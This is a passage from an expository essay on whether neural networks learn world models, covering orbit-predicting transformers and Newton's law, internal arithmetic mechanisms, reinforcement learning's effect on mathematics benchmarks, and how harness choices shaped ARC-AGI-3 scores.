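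The intervals between observations also favour the ellipse. A force determines how a planet's motion is changing at a given moment, so a network that uses it has to work forward in short steps. In the six-month data, a planet at 0.3 times the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun completes about three orbits between observations. In the weekly data, the steps are short enough for an Earth-like planet, but the star's pull moves the planet's next position only about 0.0145 of the Earth-Sun distance away from a straight-line path, which is roughly the width of one bin (0.0143). For a planet as far out as Jupiter, the shift is 27 times smaller, and a single step would rarely reveal it.

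The measure of ease therefore has to compare how much a network must represent to use a law with how much it must represent to use any other rule that predicts the training data equally well. Once a network can predict positions from ellipses, also representing the force reduces its loss by almost nothing, so it may not learn Newton's law even though the law is short and has few variables.

Researchers would have to list the rival rules before training and estimate how many features each one needs, or the rules could become another way to explain any result after the fact. Researchers could then make one rule harder to use and check whether the network switches to another.

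The ellipse also differs from an ordinary shortcut. A planet's ellipse, its place on the ellipse and the time it takes to complete an orbit contain the same information as its position, its velocity and its star's mass. Either description determines the planet's later motion, so either would count as the state. A network that represented the ellipse accurately would have a world model by the definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use, even if it did not represent force. The failure to predict forces is evidence that the network has not learned Newton's explanation of the orbit, which is a stronger requirement than representing the orbit's state.

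### Giving the network a map of space

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in how the transformer received its data. The 7,000 bins for each coordinate start as unrelated tokens, so the network initially has no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501 and far from bin 10. The usual training loss also treats a prediction that is one bin off like any other mistake.

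They examined the trained transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the bins' vectors with an R² of only about 0.86. When they plotted the recovered positions for a circular orbit, the points formed four fuzzy clumps instead of a circle.

They then studied the problem with small transformers that predicted points on simple waves. With D training tokens and V bins, the error of the recovered map followed

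1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15.

By this formula, 1,024 bins require about 25 times as much data as 64 bins for an equally good map. Increasing the size of the bins' vectors beyond about eight dimensions hardly helped. At the scale of the original experiment, more data also brought diminishing improvements, but reducing the number of bins to 128 produced a much better map.

Liu and colleagues call a poor map a deal breaker, since a network can't calculate the force without an accurate distance. But their probe read only the vectors at the transformer's input. The transformer predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have distinguished neighbouring bins somewhere, perhaps in a form that a linear probe can't read. A poor map at the input therefore makes the force harder to learn, but not impossible.

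Liu and colleagues' own solution was to give the transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This removes the need to learn a map, but it lets small errors grow when the network predicts a whole orbit, because each prediction becomes input for the next. Eventually the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. They therefore added random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct answer unchanged, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs.

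With the right amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers did better than those that used bins at every training set size. Without noise, the networks that used ordinary numbers could do worse when the training set was large. This may be why Vafa and colleagues, who tried both forms of input, found that bins worked better.

### Two positions instead of a hundred

Neither change produced a good representation of the force. Liu and colleagues got one only after they limited how many past positions the network could use. They used linear probes to compare a network given up to 100 past positions with one given only the last two.

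| Positions visible | Force, R² | Shape of the ellipse, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the long history had learned the ellipse, including its length, width and the direction of the planet's closest approach, while the network with the short history had learned the force. Between these extremes, the ellipse gradually became easier to read and the force harder to read as the history grew longer.

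We can see why by writing out the prediction for a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that is given only two positions can make the straight-line prediction directly, but it still has to account for the force. On a circular orbit of radius 1 in their data, with a time step of 0.2, the straight-line prediction is off by about 0.04, and adding the acceleration term removes almost all of that error.

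This is the best evidence that relative ease matters. The orbits were the same and the network still had to predict the next position, but making the ellipse harder to work out changed what the network represented. The ellipse could still be worked out in principle, because two positions and the time between them determine an orbit when the star's mass is known.

But the network that represented the force made worse predictions. A network that predicts from two positions is very sensitive to small errors in them, while one that fits an ellipse through many positions can average the errors out. A developer who chose the model with the lowest prediction error would have chosen the one that had not learned Newton's law.

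### Easier to learn, or partly built in?

The three changes help the network to different degrees. Ordinary coordinates show which positions are close together, as readings from any measuring instrument would. The added noise makes the network's predictions more stable but contains no information about physics. Both changes make the law easier to learn without favouring gravity over any other force.

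Limiting the history to two positions builds in part of the answer. Liu and colleagues chose two because they knew that, in Newton's mechanics, the next position depends on the current and previous ones. A researcher who didn't know the law would have to try several lengths, and choosing among them by prediction error would favour the longest. The network still had to learn how the force varies with distance, because the restriction doesn't include the inverse-square formula.

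Their data also made the task much simpler than the original. Each system had one planet, and the star always had the same mass and stayed at the origin, so the acceleration was the same function of position in every example. Vafa and colleagues had varied the star's mass between half and five times that of the Sun. When the mass is unknown, two positions give a planet's velocity but not the strength of the star's pull, so the network would need at least a third position. The change that worked in the simple system therefore can't be transferred directly to the harder one.

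Other researchers have built more physics into the network or its training. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and others in which a network designed around Newton's laws of motion recovered the law of gravity from orbital data. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) describes a more direct method for planetary models. It keeps next-token prediction but puts more emphasis on the physics by adding a penalty for errors in force, energy and angular momentum. A representation of force learned this way wouldn't be emergent in Li and colleagues' sense, because training would explicitly require the network to produce it.

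The evidence for Newton's law in the two-position network is also incomplete. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, which they acknowledge find only implicit knowledge. They didn't compare the results with those from an untrained network, which matters because the force in their data depends only on a position that the network receives as input. They didn't change the represented force to see whether the predicted position moved accordingly. They also didn't fine-tune the network on forces, so we don't know whether it would pass the test that the original transformer failed.

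### What the oracle comparison answers

Park's results with invented cities suggest that a network may contain information that fine-tuning fails to use. The planetary transformer might have represented positions and velocities well without using them to predict forces.

Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with an oracle, a simple method that receives the true state. To predict a force, the oracle averages the forces of the two labelled examples with the most similar states. It predicted forces well using the same labelled data as the transformer, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

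This rules out the possibility that the labels contained too little information, or that the search could not find the right formula from accurate predictions. It also shows that the transformer could have passed without any idea of force. The oracle contains no law of gravity and only compares states, so a network could have done well by basing new predictions on its own record of the state.

The comparison can't show whether ordinary fine-tuning would have made a network do that. The oracle receives the state as a few clean numbers and doesn't have to extract them from hundreds of activations. The test points also favour the oracle. Vafa and colleagues kept the 5,000 points whose true states were closest to those in the training data, to avoid testing the transformer on unfamiliar cases, but the oracle relies on that same closeness.

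A fairer comparison would use a transformer known to represent the state, such as one trained to output positions and velocities. If fine-tuning on forces worked for that network but failed for the original, the original probably lacked a usable representation of the state. If it failed for both, the problem would be the fine-tuning. Probing the original transformer's inner layers for velocity and distance would also help, because Liu and colleagues examined only the vectors for its bins.

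The objection matters less for people who use such models as tools for new tasks, which is the use Vafa and colleagues have in mind. A physicist who fine-tuned this transformer on a few force measurements would have got poor predictions, whatever its activations contained.

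## Arithmetic and mathematics: what extra training changes

Most developers of general language models gave chess little attention but came to focus on mathematics. Since OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, they have used reinforcement learning to train models on reasoning problems, including many whose answers a computer can check. Comparing test results from before and after this change can therefore help show the effect of extra emphasis in training.

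### Frequent numbers and familiar tasks

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on adding or multiplying two numbers, one below 100 and the other from 1 to 50. They also counted how often each number occurs in the model's public training text. The model's accuracy at multiplication differed by more than 20 percentage points between 23 and 24, though a model that had learned to multiply should do about as well with either.

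With two worked examples in the prompt, the model got 88.2 per cent of additions and 35.9 per cent of multiplications right. Razeghi and colleagues found that it was more accurate on problems whose first number was among the most frequent tenth in the training data than on those whose first number was among the least frequent tenth. The difference was 16.8 points for addition and 77.6 points for multiplication, although even the rarer numbers occurred millions of times.

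Part of the gap may arise because frequent numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to work with. When a task has an easy rule, frequency can be almost irrelevant. In another task from the same study, converting decades to years, a model only has to add a zero. Given eight examples, GPT-J-6B did this almost perfectly for both frequent and infrequent numbers.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) kept the method of addition the same but changed the number base. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. So 27 + 35 = 63, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums.

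| Base | Answer only | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Bases 9 and 11 are closest to ordinary arithmetic, but GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing. Misunderstood instructions can explain only a little of this, because GPT-4 could usually name the next number in each base (90 per cent of the time in base 9). It applied the method much more reliably after seeing examples (last column), without any change to its weights, so the low scores in the other columns don't mean that it had no general method.

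When Wu and colleagues lengthened the numbers from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 83.4 per cent in base 10 and from 38.6 to 14.6 per cent in base 9. They read the slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorisation. But if GPT-4 got each base-9 digit right 62 per cent of the time, it would solve about 39 per cent of two-digit sums and 15 per cent of four-digit ones, almost exactly what they found. A higher error rate per digit could therefore produce the steeper decline in base 9 by itself.

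The clearest early evidence that emphasis in training data matters comes from pairs of tasks that are about equally hard. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a common and a rare version of several tasks. The last row is a useful comparison because both of its versions are common.

| First version | Second version | Accuracy on first | Accuracy on second |
|---|---|---|---|
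| Decode by moving letters back 1 place | Move them back 2 places | 82% | 2% |
| Calculate (9/5)x + 32 | Calculate (7/5)x + 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort them in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Sort numbers upwards | Sort them downwards | 82% | 80% |

The formula in the second row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so web pages contain many examples of it. Alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order in the text McCoy and colleagues searched, whereas the two ways of sorting numbers differ in frequency by a factor of only 1.5. GPT-4 also decoded 76 per cent of messages encoded with a shift of three places, a cipher associated with Julius Caesar. It is hard to think of a measure of ease that would make a shift of two much harder than shifts of one and three.

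GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was as text. With a shift of 13 places, it decoded 51 per cent of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words. Many of its wrong answers were more probable as text than the right ones.

### Adding on a circle

Two studies of how networks work internally help explain why a model can be accurate on familiar sums without using an exact method. The simpler case is modular addition, the task that Huang and colleagues inserted into pretraining text. With modulus 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. Small networks trained only on this task can learn it exactly, and in 2023 Neel Nanda and others worked out how one of them did so.

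The network represents each number as an angle. Dividing a full turn by seven gives steps of 51.4°, so 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. It stores an angle as a cosine and a sine, and can add two angles, α and β, by multiplying and combining these values:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

The total is 462.9°, or 102.9° after removing a full turn, which is the position of 2. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The cosine is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

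With one circle, the neighbouring answers score 0.62, which is rather close to the correct answer's score. The network therefore uses several waves, each going round a different number of times, and adds their scores. Here are the scores for 5 + 4 with waves that go round once and twice.

| Possible answer | Once round | Twice round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
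| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The extra waves matter more with a larger modulus. With modulus 100, the neighbours of the right answer score 0.998 on the slowest wave, but −0.68 on one that goes round 37 times. The same operations work for every pair of numbers, including pairs the network never saw in training.

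### Adding with many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something much less tidy in general language models. They studied two sizes of Llama 3, along with Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find the neurons that mattered, they replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a different arithmetic problem and measured how much the answer's probability changed.

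In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to produce the right answers for a given operation. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of these neurons to simple rules. For example, one neuron responded to subtractions whose answer was between 150 and 180, and made every number in that range more likely. Others responded to a property of one input, such as whether the first number was even.

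None of these rules gives the answer by itself. The table shows how four invented rules of this kind could combine to solve 47 + 35. Each rule adds one point to every answer that fits it.

| Rule | Answers it favours | 72 | 82 | 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number is in the 40s, the other in the 30s | 70 to 88 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both numbers are odd | even numbers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The last digits are 7 and 5 | numbers ending in 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
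| The sum is between 78 and 90 | 78 to 90 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 3 | **4** | 3 |

If the last rule failed to respond to this sum, 72 and 82 would tie. Real errors seem to arise in a similar way. When Llama 3 was wrong, it had at least as many relevant neurons as when it was right, but their combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the explanation by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule reduced accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. In Pythia, switching off the 25 neurons per layer most relevant to each sum brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, so these rules had built up gradually rather than replacing an earlier method.

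As in Othello, many narrow rules worked together. But an Othello board has only 64 squares, so a network can cover nearly every pattern that makes a move legal. It can't do the same for addition, because there is always a larger sum. A model that received numbers one digit at a time might also learn a different method. Llama 3 receives each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input lacks the separate digits that people use when they carry.

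### Why the circle is easier to learn exactly

For modular addition, where numbers wrap around a circle, a network needs only a cosine and a sine for each of a few waves. Ordinary addition also requires it to keep track of size and to carry. For example, changing 998 + 1 to 999 + 1 changes every digit of the answer. The training data also differed in emphasis. The small networks trained only on modular addition, while the language models had to learn arithmetic alongside everything else in their training text. Partial rules already make most common sums in that text predictable, so an exact method would reduce the loss only a little further.

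The two methods overlap. A neuron that responds to even numbers is tracking a wave with a period of two, and finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a paper on number representations, similarly found that networks trained on six-digit addition in base 10 encoded the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, while those trained in base 15 encoded the remainders for 3, 5 and 15.

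*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) tests ease more directly by training networks on one step of the Collatz problem, which halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. The calculation was always the same, but the numbers were written in different bases. Networks needed fewer training examples to reach 90 per cent accuracy in bases where a measure of carrying was zero.

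Carrying can matter so much because, in some bases, the carry a digit passes on depends on the carry it receives. In base 6, multiplying a digit by 3 passes on a carry of 0 if the digit is 0 or 1, 1 if it is 2 or 3, and 2 if it is 4 or 5, whatever carry arrives from the right. In base 8, the digit 2 passes on a carry only if it receives a carry of 2, so a network may have to follow a chain through several digits. We can work this out from the rules before training any network, and the researchers wrote down their predictions before the runs, so this is the kind of independent measure of ease that the conditional claim needs.

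### How reinforcement learning raises emphasis

In pretraining on general text, an inexact sum, like an error about a chess move, adds almost nothing to a model's average loss. When extra training rewards correct final answers, a shortcut that narrows a sum to two equally likely answers earns the reward half the time, while an exact method earns it every time. Developers also choose the problems, so they can make mathematics as frequent as they like. Extra training therefore increases both parts of emphasis, which are how often mathematics appears and how much an error matters.

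A common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples several attempts at each problem and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right and a right answer gets a reward of 1, each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only if earlier training has made the model right at least occasionally. It can also reinforce shortcuts, because a correct answer reached by luck or bad reasoning gets the same reward as one reached by sound reasoning.

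Written reasoning also makes the task easier, because a model that writes down each digit and carry doesn't have to represent the whole sum at once. So when such a model improves, we can't attribute all of the improvement to emphasis in the training data.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of OpenAI's o1 some of the same tasks as before. GPT-4 had correctly formed a word from the second letters of a list of words only 3 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for first letters. The early version of o1 scored 99.9 per cent with second letters and 100 per cent with first letters.

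Reinforcement learning reduced the effects of pretraining on o1 but did not remove them. Frequency still mattered when the tasks were harder. If every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It was almost equally accurate at forming words from first letters and from second letters, but it used far more tokens for second letters. In decoding ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable.

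### Changed rules in 2025 and 2026

A later paper, *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), gave problems with altered rules to models that had been trained with reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent for one with 3 billion. In one problem, addition came before multiplication, which would make 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20, but the model used the normal order. These were small models, and the fall doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the habit of using the normal order, since ordinary text teaches it too.

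Researchers can now produce such tests automatically. *MatheMagic* (2025) takes calculations from a set of school problems and alters them in nine ways, for instance by swapping the meanings of + and ×. It creates the questions during the test, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

A reasoning model can also handle an unfamiliar rule by turning the problem into a familiar one. In a sample answer from *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), a model had to add 66 and 50 in base 7. It converted them to 48 and 35, added these to get 83, and converted the result back to 146. The answer is right, but the model did the addition in base 10. A model that succeeds in an unusual base may therefore have learned a useful written procedure while its internal arithmetic remains as specialised as before.

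Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, tested eight open reasoning models on addition and multiplication in bases 7 and 10, with up to ten digits and 32 attempts at each problem. They found that models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could have very different results after repeated attempts. For example, a model with a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem will almost certainly solve each one within 32 attempts, while a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest will still be at 50 per cent. We would expect the second pattern from a method that works only on some kinds of problem, and a single accuracy figure can hide this difference.

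### From 5 to 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath

The change in advanced mathematics has been much larger. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

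The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) is a corrected set of 43 problems, part of an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Some early answers may have been right but earned no credit, though this can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and the best early model had deserved credit for every one, its score would have been only about 47 per cent.

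On 6 October 2026, OpenAI went beyond problems with known answers and released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says that results without such a proof could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Outside mathematicians have had almost no time to check the manuscripts. Even when a Lean proof is valid, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim.

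These results make it hard to argue that language models can't do advanced mathematics. They don't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, since newer models can also differ in size, pretraining data and how long they reason.

### Does a better record of the state help later training?

Reinforcement learning builds on what a model can already do, so a good internal record of the state could make this training more effective. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, using a 2×2×2 Rubik's cube. This puzzle has about 3.67 million possible states, all within 11 moves of the solution.

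They trained eight-layer transformers in three ways. The first group learned only to predict the best moves from a scrambled cube. The second group learned to predict the colours of all 24 squares after a series of random moves, and then learned to predict the best moves. The third group learned both tasks at the same time.

Linear probes read the cube's state more accurately from the two groups that had learned to predict colours. Gupta and colleagues also replaced the represented cube with one that required different moves. The same two groups were more likely to choose a good move for the new cube, so they relied more on their representation of the state.

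The researchers then trained models on half of the data and used GRPO on the other half, with a reward of 1 for solving the cube and 0 for failing. This worked better than continuing the original type of training, especially on cubes that needed many moves. The gains were larger for models that had learned to predict colours, and largest for those that had learned this first.

A calculation suggests why long solutions might benefit most. Suppose a cube needs 11 moves and one mistake ruins the attempt. A model that gets each move right 90 per cent of the time has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in eight attempts. At 70 per cent per move, the chance is 15 per cent, so most groups of eight would contain no success to learn from.

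The study doesn't fully isolate the effect of the state's quality, because the group that learned colours first also received extra training on random moves, which might have helped in other ways. A fairer comparison would give every group the same extra sequences but a different quantity to predict. Gupta and colleagues describe the study as work in progress, with one type of model and one task. They also taught the models the state directly, so their results don't show that reinforcement learning would produce a good record of the state in a model that had none.

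### One domain filled in, or methods that carry over?

The progress in mathematics has two plausible explanations. The extra training may have improved models in one neglected domain and left others much as they were, as the conditional claim would predict. Or it may have taught general methods, such as splitting a problem into parts and checking each step, that also work in other domains.

The results for o1 suggest some transfer. Ciphers, sorting and forming words from second letters are unlikely to have been its main training tasks, yet the gap between their common and rare versions mostly disappeared. But OpenAI hasn't published the details of o1's training, so it may have included similar tasks. Models' failures with an altered order of operations are evidence against transfer, because that is a small change within arithmetic itself.

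Language models can struggle to solve problems in combination even when all of them are mathematical. Liu and colleagues gave their eight models pairs of unrelated problems and counted a run as successful only if both answers were right. The average success rate was 8.2 per cent on one attempt and 33.3 per cent with the largest number of attempts. Both answers had to fit within a single length limit, so some runs may have failed for lack of space. In four of the models, success on the second problem rose from 36.2 to 57.2 per cent when the prompt included the first problem's answer, although the second problem didn't depend on it. The prompts also differed in their instructions, which may explain the rise.

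Outside mathematics, *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six models to work out the consequences of imaginary changes to the world. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11. All the models did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. This fits the view that training improved the models in particular domains, but scientific scenarios may also be easier because stable laws determine more of what follows.

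The evidence best fits limited transfer. Written methods should carry over to tasks in which a model can put the relevant facts into words and check its steps, as it can when converting between number bases. They should help less when the model can't tell which facts matter or whether a step has worked. If so, progress in mathematics would be better evidence of progress in programming, where a computer can run the code, than of progress in judging the effects of a new law.

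A controlled experiment could test this by training three copies of one pretrained model with reinforcement learning, one on mathematics, one on code and one on an unrelated task with checkable answers, all with the same number of attempts. Researchers would then test every copy on chess positions and unfamiliar games, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, with and without written reasoning. If the mathematics copy improved only when it could write out its steps, it would have learned a procedure that it could also use outside mathematics. If probes and interventions also showed that it represented the board more accurately, training on mathematics would have improved its world model of a different domain.

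## Unfamiliar games, and the step from success to general understanding

All the cases so far involve tasks that appeared in a model's training, even if only rarely. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games, to test models on tasks they haven't trained on. Its developers invented every game and keep 110 of them private, so no model should have trained on the games that determine its official score. A model has to work out the rules of these games while it plays, because it can't bring a world model of them from its training.

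At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. No instructions explain what the shapes represent, what the keys do or how to complete a level. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes one public game in which small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. A player can discover this only by clicking on tiles and watching what changes.

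Every game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine rules from earlier ones. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers relied only on basic ideas such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity and characters with goals, and avoided letters, numbers and cultural symbols. They also treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs.

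### The scoring and the human baseline

The scoring rewards players who learn quickly. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and a model completes it in a actions, the model's score for that level is

(h/a)²,

with a cap slightly above 1. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level. One that needs five times as many gets 4 per cent, and ARC Prize ends the attempt at that point. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third.

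Ten members of the public tried each game without training, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. According to *Workspace Optimization* (2026), the baseline before April 2026 was the second-best player's action count, which was a stricter standard.

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two out of ten people finished each one. A forum user, momom2, objects that this procedure guarantees a high human score. The objection is fair if readers take 100 per cent to be what an average person would achieve. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance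 on ARC-AGI-3* introduces a data release covering 458 participants, so others can examine how ordinary players did. The choice of baseline doesn't affect comparisons between models, since they are all scored against the same one.

### From 0.50 per cent to 62.7 per cent

ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 of the private games. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the release in March, 0.50 per cent under the scoring rules adopted in April. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as the baseline, would score 6.7 per cent. Opus 4.6 must therefore have failed most of the first levels or needed far more actions than people did.

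ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 attempts by two slightly later models, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. The models usually noticed what an action did but failed to turn this into a rule for the whole game. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by its sixth action that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to rotate the container before pouring to copy a target pattern. Both models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris and Breakout, and wasted actions testing those games' rules.

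Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, and in July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard version of the test and 99.9 per cent on another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both as the highest scores so far.

### Why Astra has two scores

The two versions of the test use different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the game. A harness controls what the model receives at each turn, how much of the earlier game stays in view and whether the model can use tools. A language model retains no information between requests, so it can use earlier parts of the game only if the harness stores them and supplies them again.

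ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward the notes a model writes in its replies. When OpenAI examined the harness in July, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest turns once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 grids.

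OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol with settings that kept its private reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use a standard method, without any company's special settings, so that comparisons are fair. By September ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of score. The table gives Astra's results for different amounts of reasoning.

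| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning made almost no difference with OpenAI's own context management, but it mattered a great deal with the standard harness. Even so, Astra did better in the standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but a model that can't reason privately may put more of its thinking into its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

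The 62.7 per cent is the figure to compare with other models' standard scores, such as 30.16 per cent for Opus 5. The 99.9 per cent measures how well Astra plays with the memory features its developer designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. The higher figure is arguably fairer for a comparison with people, because people remember their thoughts between moves. ARC Prize nevertheless expects a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) to solve the games with the standard harness.

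With OpenAI's context management and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. But the scoring counts only actions, not the thinking between them. Testers had 90 minutes for a series of games and earned an extra $5 for each one they finished, so they had reason to try things quickly. Astra could reason at length before each move. Its 99.9 per cent run cost about $340 per game, compared with about $13 per attempted game for a human tester. Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, but it may have made up for having less experience by thinking more about each action.

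### Could practice on similar games explain the rise?

Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorising solutions, but not from practising on games of the same kind. A developer could generate thousands of small grid games with hidden rules and use them for reinforcement learning, since a computer can check whether a model has completed a level. Training would then emphasise working out such games, even if it included none of the test games.

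ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with the two earlier versions of its test, which used static puzzles on coloured grids. In a check of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI and no key matching numbers to colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the puzzles use for those numbers. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that the model's training data must have included many such puzzles, intentionally or not.

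For the new test, the designers made the private games harder than the 25 public ones and gave them different rules, so that practice on the public games would help less. A model could still have practiced on a much wider range of games, and the paper's only promise is to discount the effects of such practice "to the extent possible". ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't discuss its training data. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, but practice on similar games could have strengthened that reasoning.

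Some evidence suggests that narrow practice isn't the whole explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled when OpenAI changed the harness without new training, so the early scores partly reflected lost memory. Help aimed at particular games also transferred poorly in ARC Prize's early tests. One harness, developed on three public games, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of another game but left it at 0 on a different one. To do well on the private games, a model would have had to practise on games with very varied rules, or learn something that carries over between them. This evidence is indirect, however, because training may carry over better than a handwritten strategy does.

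The conditional claim can therefore explain Astra's success in two ways. If OpenAI trained Astra on many such games, the result is another effect of emphasis. If it didn't, Astra formed working models of worlds that its training had not emphasised, and the claim holds only if the games are easy. They are small, their rules are fixed, and successful human attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes, but nobody has measured how many states or features a player needs to represent. Inferring from Astra's success that its training emphasised such games would make the claim circular. A good test would use games in a different format, designed by people with no connection to ARC Prize after Astra was trained.

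### From success to general understanding

Scores like Astra's can seem to support a much larger conclusion. The argument for it has four steps:

1. The system succeeds across a domain.
2. Only a model of that domain could explain its success.
3. The system does the same in many domains.
4. Therefore it has a general understanding of the world.

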